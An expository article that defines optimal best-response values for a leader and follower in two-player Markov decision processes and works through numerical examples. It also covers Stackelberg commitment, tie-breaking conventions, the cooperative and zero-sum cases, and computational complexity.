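# Optimal best-response value functions in two-player Markov decision processes: definition, exact planning and computational limits

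## Markov decision processes with a second player

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker sees the state of a system and picks an action. The action earns a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it now underlies most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

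Two players can act in the same Markov decision process. One of them, the leader, fixes a policy, which is a complete rule for choosing actions. The other, the follower, knows that policy and responds with whatever earns him the most. A guard who patrols several buildings while a burglar watches her routine is in the leader's position. So is a robot pushing a box with another robot it cannot communicate with, although in that case both earn the same reward. The optimal best-response value is the most the leader can secure for herself. Computing it can be routine, too slow to be practical, or impossible, depending on details that look minor.

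### The model with one player

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). There is usually also a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its original value. Some versions instead have a horizon, which is a fixed number of steps. Farina's (2024) MIT lecture notes, *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, allow γ = 1 in that case, because a finite sum of rewards cannot diverge.

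A policy π assigns an action to each state, or a probability for each action. Its value function V(s; π) is the expected discounted total of rewards for a player who starts in s and follows π. The optimal value function V⋆(s) is the largest such total that any policy achieves, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = max over a of Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V⋆(s′)]

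In words, the best total from s is the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal.

A small example comes from Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the overlap between game theory and reinforcement learning. A corridor has three cells: left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the player where she was. Entering the right cell pays 1, after which there is nothing more to earn, and γ is 0.9. In the middle cell the best action is to go right, so

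V⋆(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V⋆(middle),

which gives 0.8 / 0.82, or 0.976. The left cell is one successful step further away, and the same kind of equation gives 0.857.

Value iteration can solve these equations when there are thousands of states and solving them by hand is impractical. It starts from any guess, such as zero everywhere, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. In the corridor, starting from zero, the first four sweeps give the middle cell values of 0.8, 0.944, 0.970 and 0.975, and the left cell values of 0, 0.576, 0.783 and 0.839. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the guesses converge to the same solution from any starting point. With a finite horizon, the value after the last step is zero, the first sweep gives the values with one step to go, the second gives the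 values with two, and so on back to the present. This is called backward induction.

### Adding the second player

Lloyd Shapley introduced the multi-player version in 1953 and called it a stochastic game, the name still used today. The players choose their actions simultaneously. The transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), now depend on both actions, as do the two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Everything else carries over, but a policy no longer has a value by itself. The leader's expected total reward, V₁(s; π₁, π₂), depends on her own policy and on the other player's, which she does not control.

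Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples illustrates this numerically. The process alternates between two states regardless of the players' actions, γ is 0.9, and he loses whatever she wins. Both players choose heads or tails. In state 0, she wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1, her heads earns 0 against his heads and 3 against his tails, while her tails earns 2 against his heads and −1 against his tails. If she plays heads 80 percent of the time in both states and he plays heads 25 percent of the time, her expected reward is −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1. Her values therefore satisfy V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9 V(0), so her value from state 0 is 6.71.

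Her value of 6.71 is high only because he is playing badly. If he knows about her 80 percent, he will always play tails in state 0 and heads in state 1. Her expected rewards then drop to −0.6 and 0.4, and the same policy is worth −1.26. The value therefore depends on both policies, and a planner who wants to value the leader's policy alone has to specify how the follower replies. The best-response value is defined by assuming that he chooses the reply that is best for him.

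The follower's goal depends on his rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are identical, the players form a team and a good reply for him is a good reply for her. If R₂ = −R₁, as in the example just given, the game is zero-sum and his best reply is the one that is worst for her. Game theorists call all other cases general-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual small example, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Their interests overlap, since both prefer 3 to 1, but do not coincide. A follower in such a game pursues his own reward without trying to help or harm the leader.

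### What a policy may depend on

In general, a policy may use the whole history, meaning everything a player has observed and done so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and possibly the time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. These restrictions matter because the number of histories grows exponentially. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4ʰ histories of length h, or about a million at h = 10 by Garrido-Merchán's count. The number of policies grows even faster, because each policy must specify an action for every history. There are about two million deterministic policies for three steps, and the number for five steps has 103 digits.

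A single player who sees the state does not need to remember the past. In a discounted MDP with an infinite horizon, some stationary policy is always optimal. With a finite horizon, some Markov policy is optimal, though usually not a stationary one, because the best action depends on how much time is left. When there is a second player and the two players' rewards differ without being exactly opposed, the leader may do better with a policy that depends on history, as Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) stress in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*. Such a policy lets the leader respond to the follower's earlier behaviour, and a follower who knows this may behave differently.

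Definitions of a history differ. In Farina's notes, it contains the past states and all players' past actions. In the model of Dibangoye and colleagues, each player remembers only the states and their own actions, so the leader can react to a follower's move only if it affected the state. The same game can have different answers under the two definitions.

A deterministic policy picks one action, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability. A lone player in an MDP never needs to randomise, because the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its actions and so cannot exceed the value of the best one. This argument fails against an opponent who knows the policy. In the heads-or-tails game of state 0, a leader who always plays heads loses 1 every time, while one who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average.

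### When players cannot see the state

So far both players have seen the state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, a single decision-maker acts without seeing it. After her action a leads to state s′, she receives an observation o with probability Z(o | s′, a), and she has to act on the history of such observations. She can compress that history into a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given everything she has seen.

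Bayes' rule keeps the belief up to date. Suppose an object sits in one of two rooms, left or right, with equal probability, and a sensor names the correct room 85 percent of the time. The sensor reports "left". The new probability of left is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85,

and a second report of "left" raises it to 0.97. If the object could move between readings, she would first push the old belief through the transition probabilities and then apply the same rule.

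Two histories that lead to the same belief give her the same future prospects, so she can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully visible MDP and write a Bellman equation for it. Even with two rooms there are infinitely many beliefs, so value iteration can no longer go through them one at a time. With a finite horizon, however, the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, so an exact algorithm can store those functions instead.

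With two players, the state may be visible to both, to one, or to neither. The burglar knows whether he is already inside, for example, but the guard may not. When neither player sees the state and each receives private observations, a belief about the state is no longer enough for planning, because the guard's expected reward also depends on the burglar's next action, which depends on observations she has not seen. If the players share a reward, the model is called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP.

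### How complexity theorists grade problems

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, so researchers first restate planning as a yes-or-no question. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard form: given a model, a number of steps and a target K, is there a policy with expected total reward of at least K?

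P is the class of questions that an algorithm can settle in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of questions where a yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find the proof quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

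PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps. Planning in a POMDP with a short horizon is in PSPACE because a program can search the tree of possible futures one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. NEXP is the version of NP in which the proof and the time to check it may both be exponentially long. Such a proof could be a table that lists what each of two players does after every possible history.

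A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for them all. It is complete if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. Bernstein and colleagues credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) with showing that, in the single-player case with a horizon shorter than the number of states, the MDP question is P-complete and the POMDP question is PSPACE-complete. Without a horizon, the POMDP question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs.

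How much a hardness result rules out depends on the class. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in NEXP. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time, so P and NEXP differ, and a NEXP-hard planning problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The same conclusion for NP-hard problems requires assuming that P and NP differ, which was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow believes that they differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. For PSPACE-hard problems, the conclusion requires assuming that P and PSPACE differ, which is also unproven.

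NP-hardness is also a poor guide to how slow the best algorithm must be. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted many researchers' assumption that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula, takes exponential time. Its algorithm is faster than exponential, though far from polynomial. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the speed-up does not extend to all of NP. For example, the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

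### What a planner has to settle first

Whose rewards count comes before anything else, because identical, opposite and merely different rewards call for different algorithms even when everybody sees everything.

Models with a leader and a follower differ in what the leader commits to. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader picks an action, and the follower sees it before picking his. In the model of Dibangoye and colleagues, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower knows the policy but not which action it will draw. In the heads-or-tails game, tossing a fair coin is worth 0 to the leader if the follower knows only that she is tossing it, and −1 if he sees how it landed. Commitment here always means commitment to a policy.

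Then comes who sees what, which covers the other player's actions as well as the state.

The last factor is the length of the horizon, which is partly the planner's choice. With discounting, she can cut off an infinite process after ℓ steps and lose at most ε of value if γ^ℓ ≤ (1 − γ)ε/m, where m is the largest possible reward in one step. For γ = 0.9, m = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 66 steps. Planning that far ahead is easy for a player who sees the state and needs only a Markov policy. A player who must plan for every history faces about 5 × 10³⁹ histories of that length, even with only two actions and two observations per step.

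## Defining the value of a policy when the other player best-responds

We assume for now that both players see the state. Once the leader commits to a policy, the follower knows how likely each of her actions is in each state. He can therefore treat her as part of the environment, which makes his problem an ordinary single-player MDP. Solving this inner problem gives his best response, which determines the value of her policy. The outer problem is to find the leader policy with the highest value.

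### The follower's MDP

Suppose the leader's policy π₁ is stationary, so that in state s she plays action a₁ with probability π₁(a₁ | s). Let R₂(s, a₁, a₂) be the follower's expected immediate reward when the players choose a₁ and a₂. He cannot see which action she will draw, but he can average over the possibilities:

r₂(s, a₂) = Σ over a₁ of π₁(a₁ | s) × R₂(s, a₁, a₂)

t(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ over a₁ of π₁(a₁ | s) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

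Her actions have dropped out. What remains is a reward function and a transition function that depend only on the state and on his own action, which is all that an MDP needs. Garrido-Merchán calls it the induced MDP. The most the follower can earn from state s, written B₂(s; π₁), satisfies its Bellman optimality equation:

B₂(s; π₁) = max over a₂ of [r₂(s, a₂) + γ Σ over s′ of t(s′ | s, a₂) × B₂(s′; π₁)]

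This is his best-response value. In the heads-or-tails game, for example, if the leader plays heads 80 percent of the time, his average reward is 0.6 for tails and −0.6 for heads, so he always plays tails. Value iteration works on the induced MDP as it does on any other. The best-response program in *Sequential Problems*, a chapter of a 2022 MIT textbook, has a five-line body. One line unpacks the game, two compute the averages, one calls a standard MDP solver, and the last returns the policy.

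Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy. The follower faces such an MDP when the leader's policy is stationary, so he has a deterministic, stationary best response, as Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) point out in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*. He may use the whole history, but this doesn't help him because the leader's next action depends only on the current state. Randomising doesn't help him either, because a single player in an MDP never gains from it.

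If her policy also depends on the time step, so do the two averages. With a finite horizon, he can then use backward induction to find a deterministic Markov best response, which may also change from step to step.

The argument covers the follower only. The leader cannot average over his actions in the same way, because his policy changes when hers does.

### When the leader remembers

Suppose the two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. The leader commits to tit-for-tat, cooperating on the first step and then copying the other player's previous action. The game has only one state, and her distribution over actions in that state is not fixed, so the averaging formulas do not apply.

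They apply again once the state includes his last action. Garrido-Merchán solves the resulting two-state MDP for γ = 0.6. The follower's best-response value is 7.81 when he has just cooperated, so that she is about to cooperate, and 4.69 when he has just defected. His best response is to defect in the first case and cooperate in the second, so he alternates forever. Starting with her about to cooperate, he would get 7.5 by always cooperating and 6.5 by always defecting. Alternating is a stationary policy on the enlarged state, although it uses memory when described in terms of the original game.

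The same construction works for any leader policy with finite memory. Each state of the follower's MDP pairs a game state with a state of the leader's memory, so a memory with k possible states multiplies the number of states by k. A leader who remembers everything needs one memory state for every history, so the follower's MDP grows exponentially with the horizon.

He also has to see what is in her memory. He can do this when she plays tit-for-tat, since she remembers only his last move. If her memory is hidden from him, his problem is a POMDP with her memory as part of the hidden state. This can happen even when both players see the state of the game. In the model of Dibangoye and colleagues, for example, the leader may react to her own past actions, which the follower never observes.

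### What the policy is worth to the leader

Let β be the follower's best response to π₁, and let r₁(s, a₂) be the leader's expected immediate reward, averaged over her own actions in the same way as his. Her best-response value satisfies

B₁(s; π₁) = r₁(s, β(s)) + γ Σ over s′ of t(s′ | s, β(s)) × B₁(s′; π₁)

This equation has no maximum because the follower has already chosen β using his own rewards, and the equation only adds up the leader's. There is one linear equation per state, so the system is easy to solve. The two players may have different discount factors, as they do in Vorobeychik and Singh's work and in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024).

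A small example shows how the leader's value can behave. At each step the leader opens a door with probability p, and the follower either goes or waits, without knowing whether the door is open. The follower gets a reward of 10 for going through an open door, which ends the game. He gets −4 for hitting a closed door and 0.2 for waiting. Both players use a discount factor of 0.9.

Until it ends, the game has a single state, so the follower has just two deterministic stationary policies. Waiting for ever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. If going at every step is worth G, then

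G = 10p + (1 − p)(−4 + 0.9G),

which gives G = (14p − 4) / (0.1 + 0.9p). His best-response value is the larger of 2 and G. The two are equal at p = 4.2 / 12.2, or about 0.344, and above that he goes.

Now suppose the leader gains 5 when the other player gets through and loses 2 each time she opens the door. If he always waits, she loses 2p per step on average and gains nothing, so her value is −20p. If he goes, her value is 3p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

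| p | His value from going | His best response | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | wait | 0 |
| 0.2 | −4.29 | wait | −4 |
| 0.32 | 1.24 | wait | −6.4 |
| 0.35 | 2.17 | go | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 5.45 | go | 2.73 |
| 1 | 10 | go | 3 |

At the switch, p = 0.344, the leader's value jumps from about −6.9 to 2.5. The follower's value does not jump, because he is indifferent there between going and waiting. Hers does because a small change in p determines whether anyone ever uses the door she gives up reward to open.

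The switch also depends on how far ahead he looks. His average immediate reward from going is 14p − 4, which exceeds the 0.2 from waiting when p is above 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.344 he still waits, because getting through would end the game and he would lose the future rewards from waiting. Some planning methods simplify the problem by assuming that the follower maximises only his immediate reward. At p = 0.32, such a method would predict that he goes and would give her value as 2.47, when it is −6.4.

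### Choosing the leader's policy

The optimal best-response value is the largest value of B₁ over the set Π of policies the leader may use:

B₁⋆(s) = sup over π₁ in Π of B₁(s; π₁)

"Sup", short for supremum, means the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some policy reaches it. In the door example it is 3, and she reaches it by always opening the door. No policy can do better, because the most she can gain is 5 − 2 = 3, once, on the first step.

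The optimum is easy to find here because her policy is a single number, so we can plot her value as a curve. A planner who only made small improvements could still miss it. Starting from p = 0.2, raising p by one percentage point lowers her value by 0.2, so she would keep lowering p until it reached 0, where her value is 0. With many states, we can't plot such a curve, and Dibangoye and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic stationary policy is NP-hard.

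The definition also leaves some choices open, beginning with the starting state. In a single-player MDP, one policy is optimal from every state, so the starting state doesn't need to be specified. Kudo and Akimoto describe a two-state game in which this fails. The version here adds specific rewards and sets γ = 0.9. The follower is in one of two rooms, and at each step the leader either lets him choose whether to stay or forces him into the other room. If he chooses to stay, the leader earns 1 and he earns nothing. If he chooses to move, he earns 1 and she earns nothing. If she forces him to move, he loses 2 and she earns nothing.

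She can keep him in the left room by leaving him free there and always throwing him out of the right one. If he moved right, he would gain 1 now but lose 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the next step, so he stays. This policy is worth 10 to her if he starts on the left and 9 if he starts on the right, since she then loses a step getting him across. The mirror-image policy, which keeps him in the right room, is worth 9 if he starts on the left and 10 if he starts on the right. No policy is worth 10 from both rooms, because he would have to stay wherever he started. Staying means giving up the 1 he gets for moving, so each room would have to be better for him than the other, which is impossible.

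Vorobeychik and Singh avoid the difficulty by fixing a probability distribution over starting states and maximising the average. If he starts on the left 60 percent of the time, keeping him there is optimal and worth 9.6. The published version of their paper contained a theorem that the leader never needs memory, but its proof wrongly assumed that some leader policy is optimal from every state. The theorem was false, and they issued a correction.

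The optimum also depends on Π, the set of policies the leader can choose from. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.6, a leader without memory cannot give the follower any reason to cooperate. He always defects, so the best she can do is defect too, which is worth 2.5. Tit-for-tat is worth 4.69 to her, even though he defects every other step. She does better still with grim trigger, cooperating until he defects and then defecting forever. He earns 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by defecting, so he cooperates, and she also gets 7.5. She could get somewhat more by defecting occasionally, since he earns a full unit more by cooperating than by defecting. A larger Π never lowers the optimum, but it enlarges the search, and policies with memory can also enlarge the follower's MDP.

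### One matrix game under different definitions

In some games, changing almost any part of the definition changes the answer. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) uses a standard one-step example. The leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
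| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the follower shares the leader's reward instead of having the payoffs shown. He answers U with R, and she gets 3, as if one planner had picked both actions. If he instead wants to minimise her reward, he plays L whatever she does, so she plays U and gets 1.

With the payoffs in the table, the result depends on whether she can commit. If both players move at the same time, she plays U, because it earns her 1 more than D whatever he does. He expects this and plays L, so she gets 1. If she can commit to a single action, she should choose D, because he then prefers R and she gets 2.

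She can do even better if she can commit to a mixture. Let p be the probability that she plays U. He expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so he plays R as long as p is below one half. Her payoff is then 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the same game to explain why commitment requires more than an announcement. Once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play U and collect 3, and a follower who suspects this will play L. The action she draws must also stay hidden until he has moved, as with the coin toss earlier. If he saw it, he would answer U with L and D with R, and no mixture would earn her more than the 2 she gets from D.

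Committing to a single action can hurt the leader. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses to paper. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that committing to the best mixed strategy is never worse for the leader than an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Conitzer's intuition is that the leader can always commit to her own part of the equilibrium. Every action the follower might have played in the equilibrium is then still a best response, so if he breaks ties in her favour, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff.

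### Ties

The condition about ties matters at p = 0.5, where the follower expects 0.5 from either action and both are therefore best responses. The leader gets 2.5 if he plays R and 0.5 if he plays L, so the inner problem does not determine her value.

The usual convention resolves ties in the leader's favour. An optimal leader policy, together with a best response chosen in this way, is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Letchford and colleagues adopt the convention so that an optimal policy exists. If ties went against the leader in the matrix game, p = 0.5 would earn 0.5. Every smaller p would earn less than 2.5, and increasing p towards 0.5, without reaching it, would always earn more. The supremum would still be 2.5, but no policy would attain it. Kudo and Akimoto instead assume a single best response, or a fixed rule for choosing one. This makes the leader's value well defined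 for each policy, though an optimal policy may still not exist.

In an MDP, the planner can apply the favourable convention in two passes. She first solves the follower's MDP and records every action that attains the maximum in his Bellman equation at each state. Any policy that uses only those actions is a best response. She then solves a second MDP with the same transitions and her own rewards, restricted to those actions. Maximising her return gives her value when ties are broken in her favour, and minimising it gives her value when they are broken against her. The first pass has to be accurate, since a rounding error in the follower's values can hide a tie or create a false one.

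When the players' rewards are identical or exactly opposed, ties don't affect her value, because replies that are equally good for him are also equally good for her. In other games, the standard defence of breaking ties in her favour is that she can usually make him strictly prefer the reply she wants by changing her policy slightly, with almost no loss to herself. In the matrix game, moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.49 lowers her payoff by 0.01 and makes R strictly better for him. Von Stengel and Zamir show that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, and that for almost all payoff matrices this interval is a single number.

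The leader cannot always break a tie by changing her policy slightly. If the follower's payoffs in the matrix game were all zero, every reply would be a best response to every policy. The leader would get 3 if the follower broke ties in her favour and 1 if the follower broke them against her, and no change to her policy would affect which happened. This is a concern in sequential models, where modellers often give a player zero reward in most states. Limits on what the leader can do have a similar effect, because they may rule out the small change that would break the tie.

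Even when the two conventions agree on the value, the policy that attains it may be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study one-step games whose payoffs come from any continuous probability distribution. With probability one, the leader's optimal commitment is unique, and it is either a single action to which the follower has only one best reply, or a mixture to which he has another best reply that leaves her strictly worse off. The matrix game shows why. As long as he keeps playing R, her payoff changes linearly with p, so she gains by moving p in one direction until he becomes indifferent. In the door example, she can move p all the way to 1, where he strictly prefers to go, so ties don't matter.

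A real follower may also make mistakes when two actions are nearly equally good. One way to allow for this is to let him choose any reply within δ of his best and assume he picks the one that is worst for her. In the matrix game she must then keep p below (1 − δ)/2, which lowers her payoff by only δ/2. Another way is to use the softmax response in *Sequential Problems*, in which he picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λQ). Here Q is what the action is worth to him, and λ controls how reliably he picks the better one. With λ = 10, committing to p = 0.5 earns her 1.5, because he plays L half the time. Lowering p to 0.49 raises this only to 1.59. Her best choice is p of about 0.32, which earns 2.27.

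## Computing the value when rewards are identical or opposite

In general, the leader has to search over policies and compute the follower's best response to each one. She can skip this search when the players' rewards are identical or exactly opposite, because one number per state then gives both players' values and a single Bellman equation can cover both. Both players still see the state in these cases.

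### Identical rewards

Suppose the players share a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A single planner who controlled both of them would face an ordinary MDP, the joint MDP, in which an action is a pair (a₁, a₂):

V⋆(s) = max over (a₁, a₂) of [R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × V⋆(s′)]

The leader controls only half of each pair, yet she can secure the whole of V⋆. Vorobeychik and Singh prove this in two steps.

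No pair of policies can earn more than V⋆, because a planner in control of both players could imitate any pair. The leader can reach V⋆ by committing to her part of an optimal policy of the joint MDP that is deterministic and stationary. Such a policy assigns one pair of actions to each state, so it splits into a part for her and a part for him. (A randomised joint policy might not split, because it can correlate the two actions through a coin toss that both players would have to see.) He could reply with his part and earn V⋆, so his best response earns exactly V⋆. Her reward is the same as his, so her best-response value is also V⋆.

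The argument holds for every starting state at once, so the planner doesn't have to specify one. The leader also gains nothing from memory or randomising.

The joint MDP is larger than either player's own problem only by a factor of the other player's number of actions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a maze in which two players move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three prizes. At each step the leader unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, which she can do in six ways, and the follower pushes the cart in one of four directions. With 49 cells and 8 possible sets of remaining prizes, the game has 392 states, each with 24 joint actions. Solving the Bellman equation therefore involves comparing 9,408 state-action pairs, which takes a computer very little time.

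The players must share a discount factor as well as a reward function. Suppose the follower can take a reward of 1 for both players now or a reward of 2 for both on the next step, after which the game ends. A leader with γ = 0.9 values waiting at 1.8 and would rather wait, but a follower with γ = 0.4 values waiting at only 0.8 and takes the reward of 1 now.

### When the follower has to guess the plan

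A joint MDP often has several optimal policies. This causes no problem if the follower knows which one the leader has adopted, because all the follower's best responses are worth the same to both players. The two robots that push a box without communicating can each solve the joint MDP, but neither sees which solution the other has picked, so their choices may be incompatible.

Suppose two robots earn 1 at each step if both push left or both push right, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, "always left" and "always right" are both worth 10. If one robot follows the first plan and the other follows the second, they earn 0 forever, even though each is carrying out its half of an optimal policy. A shared rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first optimal pair in an agreed list, solves the problem, but the designer has to install it before the robots separate.

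### A follower who makes mistakes

The proof also relies on the follower replying optimally. Otherwise, the leader may do better by committing to a policy other than its half of the best joint policy.

The simplest problem is that the best joint policy may do worse than another policy if the follower makes mistakes. Suppose the leader can choose a risky action, which gives a reward of 10 if the follower replies correctly and 0 if he doesn't, or a safe action, which gives 9 either way. The risky action is optimal in the joint MDP. Now suppose the follower is ε-greedy, meaning that he picks his best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. With two actions and ε = 0.4, he errs a fifth of the time. The risky action is then worth 8 on average, so the leader should choose the safe action.

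The leader can handle that case by averaging over the follower's mistakes in each state. A harder problem arises when her plans for later states affect the mistakes he makes now. The following numbers fit an example given by Kleine Büning and colleagues. In the first state, the follower can go left, which earns both players 3 and ends the game, or right, which leads to a second state. There the leader chooses whether both players get 1 or 0. Rewards are not discounted. The follower uses the softmax rule with λ = 1, so the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q).

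The expected reward from the start is higher if she commits to taking a reward of 0 in the second state, even though taking 1 is better once the players are there. If she commits to taking 1, he mistakenly goes right 11.9 percent of the time and the expected reward is 2.76. Committing to 0 makes going right less attractive, so he does it only 4.7 percent of the time and the expected reward is 2.86.

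Therefore, no policy is best from both states. Backward induction fixes the policy in the second state before the first, so it gives the wrong answer for a game that starts in the first state. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to a strictly increasing function of its value.

They prove the same for ε-greedy followers, who plan as if they will make no mistakes later. Let ε be 0.2, so that a follower with two actions errs 10 percent of the time. In the first state, going left earns 1 and going right leads to the second state. There, the leader can end the game at 0 or let the follower choose between 2 and −17. With his error rate, the choice is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 17 = 0.1, which is slightly better than 0. But he expects 2, so he heads right, and the value from the first state is 0.19. If the leader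 instead commits to ending the game at 0, he heads left, and the value is 0.90.

Kleine Büning and colleagues also offer an approximate method. It runs value iteration with two value functions, one for what the players will actually earn and one for what the follower expects. In the maze, and in random MDPs with 200 states and four actions per player, it earned more than having the leader play its part of the best joint policy. The advantage was largest when the follower was least reliable and had almost vanished for a softmax follower with λ = 20. The method still chooses actions in later states without regard to earlier ones, so in the 3-or-1 example it would take the 1 and earn only 2.76. It also needs a model of the follower's mistakes, which a planner would have to estimate from the follower's behaviour.

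### Opposite rewards

Now let R₂ = −R₁ and write R for the leader's reward. If the players take turns, so that only one of them acts in each state, the Bellman equation barely changes. In the lecture slides *Markov Games*, Parr (2024) writes it with a maximum in the leader's states and a minimum in the follower's.

When both act at once, neither a maximum nor a minimum is enough, because the leader may need to randomise. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, solved this case by treating each state as a one-step game. Given a guess V for the values of the states, the one-step game at s has the payoffs

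M(a₁, a₂) = R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × V(s′)

The value of M, val[M], is the largest expected payoff that she can guarantee with a mixture of her actions, whatever he does. A linear program computes it. Replacing V(s) by val[M] in every state gives a new guess. Sorin calls this step the Shapley operator in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. Instead of using a discount factor, Shapley assumed that every step has some chance of ending the game, which has the same effect.

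The operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two guesses multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof in modern notation. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. The payoffs in the corresponding one-step games then differ by at most γd, because each payoff is the same reward plus γ times an average of the guesses. The amount that any given mixture guarantees therefore also differs by at most γd, and so does the best guarantee. Applying the operator repeatedly thus converges to the unique solution V⋆ from any starting point, as value iteration does in an MDP.

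The leader can secure V⋆(s) from any starting state s by playing, in each state, the mixture that solves the one-step game with V⋆ as the value of the next state. If the game stopped after t steps and gave her a final reward of γᵗV⋆(s′), where s′ is the state reached, this strategy would guarantee her an expected total of at least V⋆(s). As t grows, both that final reward and the total discounted reward after step t shrink to zero, so she is guaranteed at least V⋆(s) in the endless game as well. The follower can hold her to V⋆(s) by the same argument with the roles reversed.

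Her optimal best-response value is therefore V⋆, which is what she would get if the players chose their policies simultaneously. Farina notes in his statement of Shapley's theorem that it makes no difference whether the players may use all policies or only stationary ones. Her guarantee holds against every reply, so a mistake by the follower cannot leave her worse off here.

In the heads-or-tails game, the next state doesn't depend on the actions, so the continuation value adds the same amount to every payoff and we can find each state's mixture separately. A single round has value 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and in both states she should toss a fair coin. So V(0) = 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), which gives V(0) = 4.74. Playing heads 80 percent of the time was worth −1.26 against a best response.

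### An exact value that is not a fraction

Consider a game with one state and γ = 0.9. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 + 0.9V | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Only top-left continues play. The other three cells end the game.

Neither player should be predictable, so she chooses the probability of Top that makes both columns equally good for him. For a two-by-two game of this kind with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the value is (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c). Here that gives

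V = (2 + 0.9V) / (6 + 0.9V)

Starting from V = 0, repeated substitution gives 1/3 ≈ 0.333, then 23/63 ≈ 0.365, then 163/443 ≈ 0.368. The error shrinks about elevenfold with each step, much faster than γ alone guarantees, because the players reach the top-left cell only about 10 percent of the time.

Multiplying out gives 0.9V² + 5.1V − 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is V = (3√41 − 17)/6, about 0.36823. This value is irrational, even though every reward, probability and discount factor in the game is rational. MDPs and turn-based games with rational inputs always have rational values, because optimal deterministic policies turn the Bellman equations into linear equations. With simultaneous moves, the equations can be quadratic or of higher degree. The leader's best policy, which plays Top with probability about 0.316, is also irrational, so a program that stores only fractions can't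 represent the value or the policy exactly.

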